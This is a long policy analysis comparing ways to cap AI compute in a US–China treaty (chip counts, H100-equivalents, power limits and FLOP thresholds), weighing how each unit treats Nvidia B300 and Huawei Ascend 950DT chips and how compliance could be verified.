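Computing power can still grow under a chip limit, because developers can replace old chips with faster ones. If American developers replaced their B300s with Rubins and Chinese developers replaced their 950DTs with Ascend 960s, the American lead in 4-bit computing power per chip would grow from 6.7 times to almost 9 times. If the 960s were late and Chinese developers were still using 950DTs, the lead would exceed 17 times. A chip limit also wouldn't reduce Nvidia's advantages in manufacturing and packaging.

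A limit on the number of chips also makes it worthwhile to put more silicon into each package, since a package with four dies counts the same as one with two. Chinese developers would get the most from a limited allowance by filling it with foreign chips. An H200 is almost twice as fast as a 950DT at 8 bits, so a simple count would make every imported or smuggled Nvidia chip more valuable.

"Chip" can mean either a finished package or a die inside it. The choice doesn't affect a comparison of the B300 and the 950DT, which each have two compute dies, but it does affect comparisons of older chips. The H100 has one die and Huawei's Ascend 910C has two, so at 16-bit precision the H100 is 1.3 times as fast per package and 2.5 times as fast per die. Changing a limit from a number of packages to the same number of dies would halve the number of 910Cs that China could keep and leave the number of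 H100s unchanged.

Nvidia first named its Rubin rack the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages. A limit of 144 "GPUs" would have allowed one rack under the first count and two under the second. A die count would also need to exclude dies that do no arithmetic, such as Rubin's memory stacks and separate input/output dies.

### The 16-H100e rule

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent as computing capacity "equal to one NVIDIA H100 SXM accelerator", the server version of the H100, which it rates at 15,824 in total processing performance (TPP). Its limit for an unmonitored cluster, 16 H100e, is therefore a TPP of 253,184. At 4 bits, the conversion works like this:

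B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 TPP, or 3.41 H100e

Ascend 950DT: 2,010 × 4 = 8,040 TPP, or 0.51 H100e

Dividing 16 by these factors gives 4.7 B300s or 31.5 Ascend 950DTs, so the fifth B300 or the 32nd Ascend takes a cluster over the limit.

The same definition also covers any cluster with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, which undoes much of this adjustment. A 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes, so the ninth chip exceeds the memory limit, although only the 32nd would exceed the computing limit. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so the fifth chip exceeds both limits. The largest unmonitored cluster would therefore contain four B300s, worth 13.7 H100e, or eight 144-gigabyte 950DTs, worth 4.1 H100e. With the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026, it would contain 13 chips, worth 6.6 H100e.

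The memory test is meant to stop developers from spreading an illegal training run over many small clusters. Nvidia's cut-down H20 has roughly a sixth of an H100's processing power but more memory and bandwidth. With a limit on computing power alone, a developer could connect around 100 H20s without being monitored, but the memory test lowers that number to 13. The test restricts Huawei's customers more because Huawei pairs a weak processor with a lot of memory. The larger 950DT has about 280 gigabytes per H100e, compared with 84 in the B300.

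At this size the inequality isn't very serious, because a cluster above the limit is still legal if inspectors can monitor it. A treaty that used the same two tests to ban large clusters would give the United States more than three times as much computing power as China, even though both would nominally have the same limit in H100e.

### A ceiling of 100,000 H100e

Without a memory test, a ceiling of 100,000 H100e allows about 29,000 B300s or 197,000 Ascend 950DTs. Both clusters have the same peak speed at 4 bits, but at the prices Epoch AI assumes, the B300s would cost about $1.2 billion and the Ascends about $3.9 billion. The Ascend cluster would also need more than 60 per cent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China would therefore find it much harder than the United States to use its full allowance, even though the ceiling is the same for both.

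Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia would break a limit of 100,000 chips but comply with a limit of 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e, from a mixture of Ascend 910C and 910B chips. A 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e and a 910B less, so the site must have more than 100,000 chips. It would comply with the H100e limit at least until early 2028, when Epoch AI projects that its capacity will reach 141,000 H100e.

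According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. That puts Colossus 2 at more than 1.1 million H100e. A ceiling of 100,000 H100e per site would require SpaceX to switch off over nine-tenths of the computing power there, while Huawei could still expand.

### Number formats and memory

The draft's definition treats 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and a TPP of 15,824 as equivalent. They are for the H100, but a B300 is worth 2.3 H100e by its 16-bit speed and 3.4 by its 4-bit TPP. Under the computing test alone, an unmonitored cluster could contain seven B300s if they are measured by 16-bit speed, but only four if they are measured by 4-bit TPP. The 950DT's value hardly changes, at 0.56 H100e by its 16-bit speed and 0.51 by its 4-bit TPP, so a dispute about formats would mostly concern Nvidia's chips.

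Under a ceiling, a high rating is a disadvantage because a highly rated chip uses up more of the allowance. Washington would want the B300 rated at 8 or 16 bits, which developers use for training. Beijing would prefer 4 bits, and could argue that a treaty should count the fastest speed a chip can reach, since developers may learn to train at lower precision. The choice affects national totals too. IFP puts the US lead over China in AI computing power produced in 2026 at 21 times if it rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 8 bits, and 49 times if it rates them at 4 bits.

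Some chips don't support the chosen format. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100e from peak 8-bit speed, using either floating-point numbers or integers. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's government set its 2025 target for national computing capacity at 32 bits, at 300 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This target can't be converted into H100e without knowing which chips will meet it, because chips differ in how much they speed up at lower precision.

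A unit based on memory bandwidth gives another result, because the B300 has only twice the bandwidth of the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 production has nearly 200 times the total computing power of the chips Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but only 71 times the total memory bandwidth. For 2028, it expects ratios of about 100 for computing power and 32 for memory bandwidth.

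| Limit of 100,000 units | B300s allowed | Ascend 950DTs allowed | US cluster's 8-bit speed relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4.4 times |
| H100e, from TPP at 4 bits | 29,000 | 197,000 | 0.65 times |
| H100e, from 8-bit speed | 44,000 | 192,000 | 1.0 times |
| H100s with the same memory bandwidth | 42,000 | 84,000 | 2.2 times |

If the unit is TPP at 4 bits, an American developer who trains at 8 bits would have a third less peak speed than the Chinese rival. Using memory bandwidth as the unit would more than halve China's allowance, because Huawei's chips compare best on that measure. A Chinese negotiator should therefore resist any unit on which Huawei's chips score highly.

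Bandwidth deserves some weight because training now includes a lot of text generation. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many possible answers and the developer trains it on their scores. Producing the answers takes most of the time, and text generation often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026). In *Inference Performance Index*, Li (2026) proposes a measure for Epoch AI that combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times, according to *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026). A ceiling in H100e would have missed much of that growth.

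But bandwidth is no more universal a measure than FLOP/s. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the usual figure for high-bandwidth memory leaves out accelerators that keep their memory on the processor itself, such as those made by Groq and Cerebras. It adds that chips with different architectures may do different amounts of useful work per FLOP. Neither problem affects a comparison of the B300 with the 950DT, which are similar in both respects. But a treaty that relied on one measure would encourage developers to buy chips that score low on it.

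### Poor software

Peak speed does not reflect software quality, so it overstates what a developer can do with a chip whose software is poor. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them, partly because of software.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compare the 950DT with the GB300, which combines B300s with Nvidia host processors. They estimate that one GB300 accelerator is worth about two 950DTs in memory, three to five in peak speed or in generating text, and eight to ten in frontier training. If the training estimate is right, a Chinese cluster at the 100,000-H100e ceiling would train at 67 to 84 per cent of the American cluster's real speed when the unit is TPP at 4 bits, and at 44 to 55 per cent with the 8-bit unit.

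The upper end of that range depends on a generous assumption about how much of their peak speed Nvidia's chips sustain. For a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days and 50,000 GB300s about five. To finish in five days, each GB300 would have to sustain 1.1 petaFLOP/s, or 49 per cent of its 16-bit peak. Beam's developers reached 18 per cent on B300s, including restarts. At that rate, a GB300 would be only 3.6 times as fast as a 950DT by the same calculation. Large American developers probably achieve more than 18 per cent, especially if they train at 8 bits, but the range is too wide to justify writing a factor of eight or ten into a treaty.

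A Chinese estimate comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who, according to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, described 16,000 Huawei accelerators as equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models on Ascend chips but too favourable to Huawei for frontier training. The ratio is close to the 4.4 calculated from peak 8-bit speed, which is some evidence that the two countries could agree on a number close to these.

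### Ways to set the factors

Peak ratings require the least disclosure. Manufacturers would have to publish each chip's speed in every format, its memory and its number of working cores, and an independent laboratory could test samples, as US rules already require for H200s sold to China. The core count is needed to distinguish the three versions of the Ascend 950DT, because a single conversion factor would be wrong for at least two of them. At 4 bits, the fastest version counts as 0.51 H100e and the slowest as 0.39, so a ceiling of 100,000 H100e allows 197,000 of the fastest or about 254,000 of the slowest.

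The parties could instead run the same tasks on both chips and take the ratio of the results. InferenceX, a public benchmark for running AI models, is a possible starting point. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes it as vendor-neutral and reproducible, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* analyzes the 950DT running DeepSeek's V4 model. A treaty would need a similar benchmark for training.

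Companies that enter benchmarks normally want a high score, and SemiAnalysis warns that they often submit software built for the test. Under a ceiling, each country would want its own chips to score low, and slow software is easy to write. One solution would be to let each side tune the software for the other's chips and count the best result. Nvidia and Huawei would then have to give their rivals working chips, compilers and low-level documentation. Huawei has already released many parts of its software as open source. The United States would have to let Chinese engineers use B300s, which it doesn't allow China to buy, perhaps at a laboratory in a third country.

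A third method would use the speed of real training runs. Developers would have to disclose the number and type of chips, the duration of the run, the amount of computation, and the time lost to failures, which few do now. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that developers seldom disclose the hardware used to train them. The Chinese company Meituan announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, but it didn't publish the duration, utilisation or failure rate. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham had to assume that the cluster made progress between 40 and 75 per cent of the time. That range alone leaves the real speed uncertain by a factor of almost two.

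Rating chips by their performance in real runs also creates a lasting allowance for a temporary weakness. Suppose the parties decided that nine 950DTs equal one B300 in training, and let China have 264,000 of them to match 29,000 B300s. If Huawei's software then caught up with Nvidia's, the Chinese cluster would be a third more powerful than the American one. The parties could revise the factor whenever Chinese software improved, but each revision would reduce the number of chips Chinese developers could have, which would give them a reason to hide improvements.

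Peak speed is the safest basis for a ceiling, because it is hard for manufacturers to disguise and changes only when the hardware does. It is unfair to the side with worse software, but that side can reduce the unfairness by improving its software. A joint benchmark would still help detect chips whose peak ratings are badly misleading.

### Adding up different chips

American companies face a version of the same problem, because they use chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how much of their computing power goes into making AI more capable and how much into serving customers or other uses. Each company would record the type of chip and the number of hours for every job. It would multiply the hours by a conversion ratio for that chip and add up the results in a unit such as H100e-hours:

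total = (ratio₁ × hours₁) + (ratio₂ × hours₂) + …

Larsen and Dean (2026) call these "quality-adjusted GPU-hours" in the version they posted under the same title. The company would publish its ratios with every disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the result.

The ratios used to convert chips to a common unit can affect the result more than auditing errors do. A company might use 10,000 B300s for research and 50,000 H100s for its customers. Depending on which number format is used to compare the chips, a B300 can legitimately count as 3.4 H100s or 2.3, so research takes either 41 or 31 per cent of the company's computing power. That difference is larger than the error of about 6 per cent that Dean and Larsen estimate could remain after thorough auditing, even if companies tried to cheat. Publishing the ratios at least allows outsiders to redo the calculation.

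Some errors that don't affect their scheme would distort a treaty limit. The scheme measures shares of one company's total, so the shares stay the same even if every conversion ratio is 20 per cent too high. A ceiling in H100e is an absolute number, so the same error would allow both countries a sixth fewer chips than intended.

### Factors by chip type or by country

A treaty could avoid most of this work by giving each country its own chip limit, for example 100,000 for the United States and 670,000 for China. These limits would be roughly fair if Chinese developers used only 950DTs. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and all of them would fit under the Chinese limit. They equal 600,000 H100e, while 100,000 B300s equal 340,000 H100e by 4-bit TPP or 227,000 by 8-bit speed. Limits meant to compensate China for weaker chips would then allow it about twice as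 much computing power as the United States.

Negotiators could base the national factor on the average chip in China's fleet, but smuggling makes that average hard to measure, and American policy can change it. McGuire calculates that exporting three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, so a single licensing decision could make the average out of date. The average is also a poor guide to the clusters that matter most. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

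Setting the conversion factor by chip type avoids these problems. An H200 would count as one H100e in both Shenzhen and Texas, and a 950DT as about half of one in either place. Replacing domestic chips with imported ones of the same total rating would give Chinese developers no more room under the ceiling, although the imported chips would still have better software. Chinese developers get less out of their hardware, which is the main argument for a national factor, but most of that disadvantage comes from the software written for Ascend chips. It is therefore tied to the chip, and it disappears when the same developers use Nvidia's.

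The parties should add up the ratings for each cluster as well as for each country. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham explain that accelerators from different Chinese makers can't simply be combined into one tightly synchronised cluster, because they use different software, networks and number formats. They can still be used for separate experiments or to serve customers. A national total of 100,000 H100e spread across chips from five makers is therefore less useful for training a large model than the same total in one cluster.

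### Disputed factors and misdeclared chips

If the two sides use different conversion factors, one may consider a cluster legal while the other considers it illegal. A cluster of 40,000 B300s counts as 91,000 H100e by 8-bit speed and 137,000 by 4-bit TPP. If China announced a trigger at 100,000 H100e without specifying the number format, an American company with this cluster could cross the trigger while believing it was 9 per cent below.

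Under the draft treaty, either country could veto a new definition. A veto keeps the existing definition in force, which favours whichever side benefits from its ambiguity. The director-general of the treaty's technical body can change the size limit for clusters immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. The parties could prevent a stalemate by agreeing in advance that a disputed chip counts at its highest rating in any format. A country that wanted a lower rating would then have to produce the evidence. The draft already has a similar rule for counting the operations in a training run.

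Every new chip also needs a conversion factor before it goes into use, because a chip that isn't on the agreement's list effectively counts as zero. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that an agreement must specify which types of chip to track, and their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards.

An operator who wanted to cheat would declare strong chips as weaker ones. A company that declared 100,000 B300s as H100s would hide about 240,000 H100e by the 4-bit measure. A speed test might not expose this, because the operator could slow the chips down during inspections. Physical evidence is harder to fake, since a B300 has two large compute dies and eight memory stacks, while an H100 has one compute die. Scher and colleagues would require each country to register the type, quantity, location and, where available, serial number of the chips in every covered cluster within 120 days, and to update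 the register every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers with factory records if the manufacturers shared those records.

Such a register would work best for chips that were sold legally. A Chinese company with smuggled B300s would have to report serial numbers that could lead American investigators to the seller. It would have a strong reason to hide the chips or declare them as something else, unless the treaty protected both buyer and seller from prosecution.

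## Limits on electric power

A limit in megawatts avoids disputes over conversion factors, and a rival country can roughly check compliance by satellite. But Chinese chips do less computation per watt. With the previous generation of chips, an American site would have 2.3 times the computing power of a Chinese site under the same power limit. With the current generation, it would have more than four times as much. Electricity is plentiful in China, and developers there run short of chips long before power, so a legal limit on power would restrain them much more than the grid does.

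### What shows from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation estimates the size of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units sit on the roof or around the building, because the chips give off so much heat. There is a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation connects it to the grid. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

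Scher and colleagues add that large sites have distinctive heat signatures, and that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. The transmission lines needed for that much power are visible even in public satellite images. Observers can look for these signs without anyone's permission, but inspectors have to enter the building to count chips.

Epoch AI estimates power capacity from these pictures by counting the cooling units, measuring their fans and estimating how much heat they can remove. For one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, it used seven cooling towers to reach an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the power available to computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Larger errors happen, as when it mistook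 the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and arrived at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

A site's cooling equipment indicates how much power it could use, which may be more than it does use. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that four buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI expects the buildings to use 216 megawatts once all are running, because only about 76 per cent of the rack space in the area is reportedly occupied. A treaty would have to specify whether it limits capacity, which outsiders can estimate, or actual consumption, which requires a meter.

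### From megawatts to computing power

The computing power of a site follows from its electricity supply in three steps:

compute = (facility power / overhead) × performance per watt × utilisation

The overhead is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The rest of the power goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI assumes an overhead of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. With an overhead of 1.25, a 100-megawatt site has 80 megawatts for computing.

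Performance per watt should cover the whole system, including the network. For the previous generation, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives SemiAnalysis's figures of 145 kilowatts for the GB200 NVL72 and 559 for the CloudMatrix 384. At 16 bits, that makes:

GB200 NVL72: 180 / 145 = 1.24 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt

CloudMatrix 384: 300 / 559 = 0.54 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt

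Multiplying by 80,000 kilowatts gives each site's peak speed, and multiplying that by 40 per cent utilisation gives the speed it would sustain in training.

| 100-megawatt site | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 80 megawatts | 80 megawatts |
| Accelerators | about 40,000 | about 55,000 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Speed at 40 per cent utilisation (FLOP/s) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
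| H100e, from 16-bit speed | about 100,000 | about 43,000 |

The Huawei site has more chips and less than half the computing power. Running the formula backwards gives the power each side needs for the same result:

facility power = compute × overhead / (performance per watt × utilisation)

To sustain 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the Nvidia site needs 100 megawatts and the Huawei site about 230. The gap widens if the American operator also cools its site more efficiently. With an overhead of 1.2 in the United States and 1.4 in China, a Chinese site would need 2.7 times as much power as an American one, instead of 2.3 times.

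Each of the two reference clusters of current chips needs about 190 megawatts, so 100 megawatts can power roughly 53,000 B300s or the same number of Ascend 950DTs. To match the computing power of 100 megawatts of B300s, a Chinese developer using 950DTs would need about 410 megawatts at 16-bit precision, 440 at 8-bit and 670 at 4-bit. For these chips, a power limit is as unequal as a limit on the number of chips. A power limit was less unequal for the previous generation, because Huawei's 910C drew less power than the Nvidia chip it competed with.

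### The 10-megawatt detection estimate

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection on a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

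Their equivalent of 10,000 H100e allows one kilowatt for each H100, but the same 10 megawatts contain very different amounts of computing power in the two countries' fleets:

| Hardware | Computing power of a 10-megawatt site | Power needed for 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 4,300 H100e | 23 megawatts |
| Nvidia B300 | 12,000 H100e | 8 megawatts |
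| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,700 H100e | 37 megawatts |

The two older systems are rated by their 16-bit speed and the newer chips by their 8-bit speed. A site full of 950DTs reaches the detection line with less than a quarter of the computing power of a site full of B300s. An American project of 10,000 H100e could be slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably, while a Chinese project with the same computing power would be well above the line.

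The same asymmetry means that a power trigger gives Washington earlier warning of Chinese projects than it gives Beijing of American ones. If each country announced that it would respond to any rival site above 100 megawatts, the United States would be alerted to a Chinese site using 950DT chips at about 27,000 H100e, while China would be alerted to an American site using B300 chips only at about 120,000 H100e.

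A 10-megawatt trigger would also catch many sites unrelated to frontier AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Some cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 megawatts. Ten megawatts is a reasonable threshold for asking questions about a site, but much too low to justify attacking it.

New chips will make any fixed power limit more unequal. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the data centre has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of computing equipment, or 840 H100e per megawatt. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. At Horinger, the figure is expected to fall from 476 per megawatt to about 400 in early 2028. Its next building will use Ascend 950s, which Epoch AI assumes will add 37,000 H100e for 135 megawatts, or 274 per megawatt, less than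 the 910Cs already there. On these projections, Google's advantage per megawatt over Huawei would grow from 1.8 times to 5.7 times in about two years.

### China's electricity supply

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). That is an average of about 1,200 gigawatts. At 1.9 kilowatts each, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would draw less than 3 gigawatts, or 0.25% of that average.

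China's electricity supply is still growing. The country plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total installed capacity. DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026) reports that the country's energy plan for those years includes demand from AI for the first time. Chinese computing centres of all kinds used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, under 2 per cent of national consumption, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). The National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 billion by 2030, about 6 per cent of national consumption.

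A country can have enough electricity overall and still be slow to connect a particular data centre. Wang Zesen, a researcher at the grid operator for northern Hebei, told Yicai Global that connecting a data centre to a high-voltage substation takes at least three to five years. Data centres already use more than 10 per cent of the electricity in that region. American developers face similar delays and have a smaller grid. Yew and Wen quote OpenAI's warning that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if this "electron gap" persists.

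Chinese local governments also reduce the cost of running inefficient chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that subsidies were cutting energy bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres if they used domestic chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Data centres with foreign chips don't qualify. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the provinces offering the discount include Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and that it followed complaints from technology companies about the cost of running domestic chips.

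A 50 per cent discount on electricity almost makes up for the inefficiency of Huawei's older system, CloudMatrix. CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as the NVL72, so at half price its electricity costs about 15 per cent more per operation. The discount falls further short for the 950DT, which would still cost 2.2 times as much to power as a B300 for the same 8-bit computing.

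Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an AI chip. Tom's Hardware puts the subsidised price of electricity at about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 950DT that needs 1.9 kilowatts costs about $930 a year to power, while Epoch AI assumes that the chip costs $20,000 to buy. Even if electricity cost twice as much, few developers who could get the chips would leave them switched off to save on power.

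Subsidies and new power stations can't relax a treaty limit. Under a ceiling of 100 megawatts per site, a Chinese developer could no longer make up for weak chips by using more of them, as Huawei does now. A developer with enough chips for a 400-megawatt site would lose three-quarters of its computing power there, even if the local grid had electricity to spare.

The ceiling would nonetheless take more computing power from the United States, because its largest sites are much bigger. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the Abilene data centre in Texas has about 1,019,000 H100e on 824 megawatts of computing equipment, nearly 13 times the computing power of Horinger. If both sites had to cut their computing equipment to 80 megawatts, Abilene would keep about 99,000 H100e and Horinger about 38,000, reducing Abilene's lead to 2.6 times.

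### Assuming the wrong chips

To estimate a site's compute from its power, an observer has to guess which chips it uses. This is difficult in China because developers use smuggled Nvidia hardware as well as domestic accelerators. A 200-megawatt site would have about 55,000 H100e if it were full of Huawei 950DTs and 239,000 if it were full of Nvidia B300s. If the United States had announced a trigger at 100,000 H100e, American analysts who assumed Huawei chips at a site with B300s would miss a cluster more than twice the permitted size. If they assumed B300s and the site had Huawei chips, the United States might threaten or attack a cluster about half the permitted size.

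Horinger is one of the easier sites to estimate because Huawei owns both the site and the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales in the months before each building opened, and estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were running. Their 90 per cent confidence interval for the site's computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If Horinger used the same chips as Abilene, its 170 megawatts would provide about 210,000 H100e, far above that interval.

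A site that DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia is harder to assess. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there as part of a gigawatt-scale project. Those chips would need only about 300 megawatts and would provide 83,000 H100e. At one gigawatt, the whole site would have about 270,000 H100e if it used only 950DTs, but about 920,000 if B300s used the remaining 700 megawatts. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the Ascend chips to serve its customers and not for training, so the site could set off a trigger meant for training runs without training any models.

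Sales records help to narrow the range, but smuggled chips don't appear in them under their real owner, so estimates based on them are more likely to understate a Chinese site's computing power than to overstate it. More satellite images would help little, since they mostly refine the estimate of electric power, which is already fairly good.

Monitoring the hardware more directly gives better evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using records from data centre equipment suppliers, inspections, and cameras that would show whether anyone had moved or tampered with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding the buildings that house them. An observer with such a record would know which chips a site contained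 before measuring its power.

A power meter at the site could help to distinguish a cluster used for training from one that serves customers, because training makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a method that tracks this rhythm detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The observer would still need to know the chip type to calculate the cluster's computing power.

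Identifying the chips improves a compute estimate more than measuring the power precisely. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, while confusing a 950DT with a B300 changes the compute estimate by a factor of 4.4. An inspector could correct the larger error by checking the chip model in each hall, but that requires the host country's consent, which a power limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

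## Limits on training operations and processing speed

A limit on the total number of operations in a training run is the same for Nvidia's chips as for Huawei's, but a developer with weaker chips takes longer to reach it. At 8 bits, the American reference cluster would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days, while the Chinese one would need more than five weeks.

The level of the limit matters as much as the unit. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would leave much of the frontier work in the United States unrestricted.

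### Time, energy and cost

The size of a run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The 40 per cent utilisation assumed for both reference clusters probably overstates what Huawei's chips achieve, because Epoch AI considers their software less mature. With 40 per cent for the B300s and 30 per cent for the 950DTs, the clusters sustain these speeds at 8 bits:

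B300: 100,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Ascend 950DT: 100,000 × 1.03 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 = 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

At these speeds, 10²⁶ operations would take the American cluster 6.4 days and the Chinese one 37 days. If the Huawei chips also reached 40 per cent, they would need 28 days.

| To reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 8 bits | 100,000 B300s | 100,000 Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6.4 days | 37 days |
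| Electricity | 29 gigawatt-hours | 171 gigawatt-hours |
| Cost of electricity | $1.6 million | $9.6 million |
| Cost of using the chips | $18 million | $51 million |

The table uses China's subsidised electricity price for both clusters and spreads the purchase price of the chips over an assumed four-year life. Under these assumptions, the Chinese run costs about three times as much as the American one, though neither cost would deter a large company. The difference in cost is smaller than the difference in time because a 950DT costs half as much as a B300.

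The difference in time matters more if crossing the limit triggers a response. Suppose each country announced that it would respond to any rival run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each learned of a run on the day it began. The United States would have 37 days to protest, negotiate or prepare a harsher response before a Chinese run crossed the limit, while China would have less than a week before an American run did. Raising the limit for American runs to 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would give China the same 37 days, but an American run could then use almost six times as much compute before crossing it.

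A limit on the size of each run also allows any number of runs. In 90 days, the American cluster could complete 14 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and the Chinese cluster could complete 2. The American developer could use its 12 additional runs to test new methods and apply what it learned to its next permitted run.

### Operations at different precision

A compute threshold counts an operation on 4-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers unless it specifies otherwise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ FLOP to identify "controlled models". California's frontier AI law also uses 10²⁶. The European and Californian thresholds set a number of operations but do not specify a bit length.

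The format changes how soon a cluster reaches such a line:

| Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 B300s | 100,000 Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 13 days | 70 days |
| 8 bits | 6.4 days | 37 days |
| 4 bits | 2.1 days | 19 days |

Every run in the table uses the same total FLOP, but the runs would not produce equally good models, because calculations with fewer bits are less accurate. Under a ceiling on total FLOP, a developer gets the most from each permitted operation by using 16 bits and accepting a longer run. This is easy for the American developer, whose 16-bit run would take 13 days. The Chinese developer's would take 70 days, which is a stronger reason to settle for 8 bits.

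Huawei's recent 950DT chip lets developers choose among three 8-bit floating-point formats, including Huawei's own HiF8, and one 4-bit format, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The older 910C handles 8-bit numbers only as integers. A rule that counted only floating-point operations would leave out this integer arithmetic, which developers could use to generate the practice answers for reinforcement learning. The rule should therefore count integer operations too.

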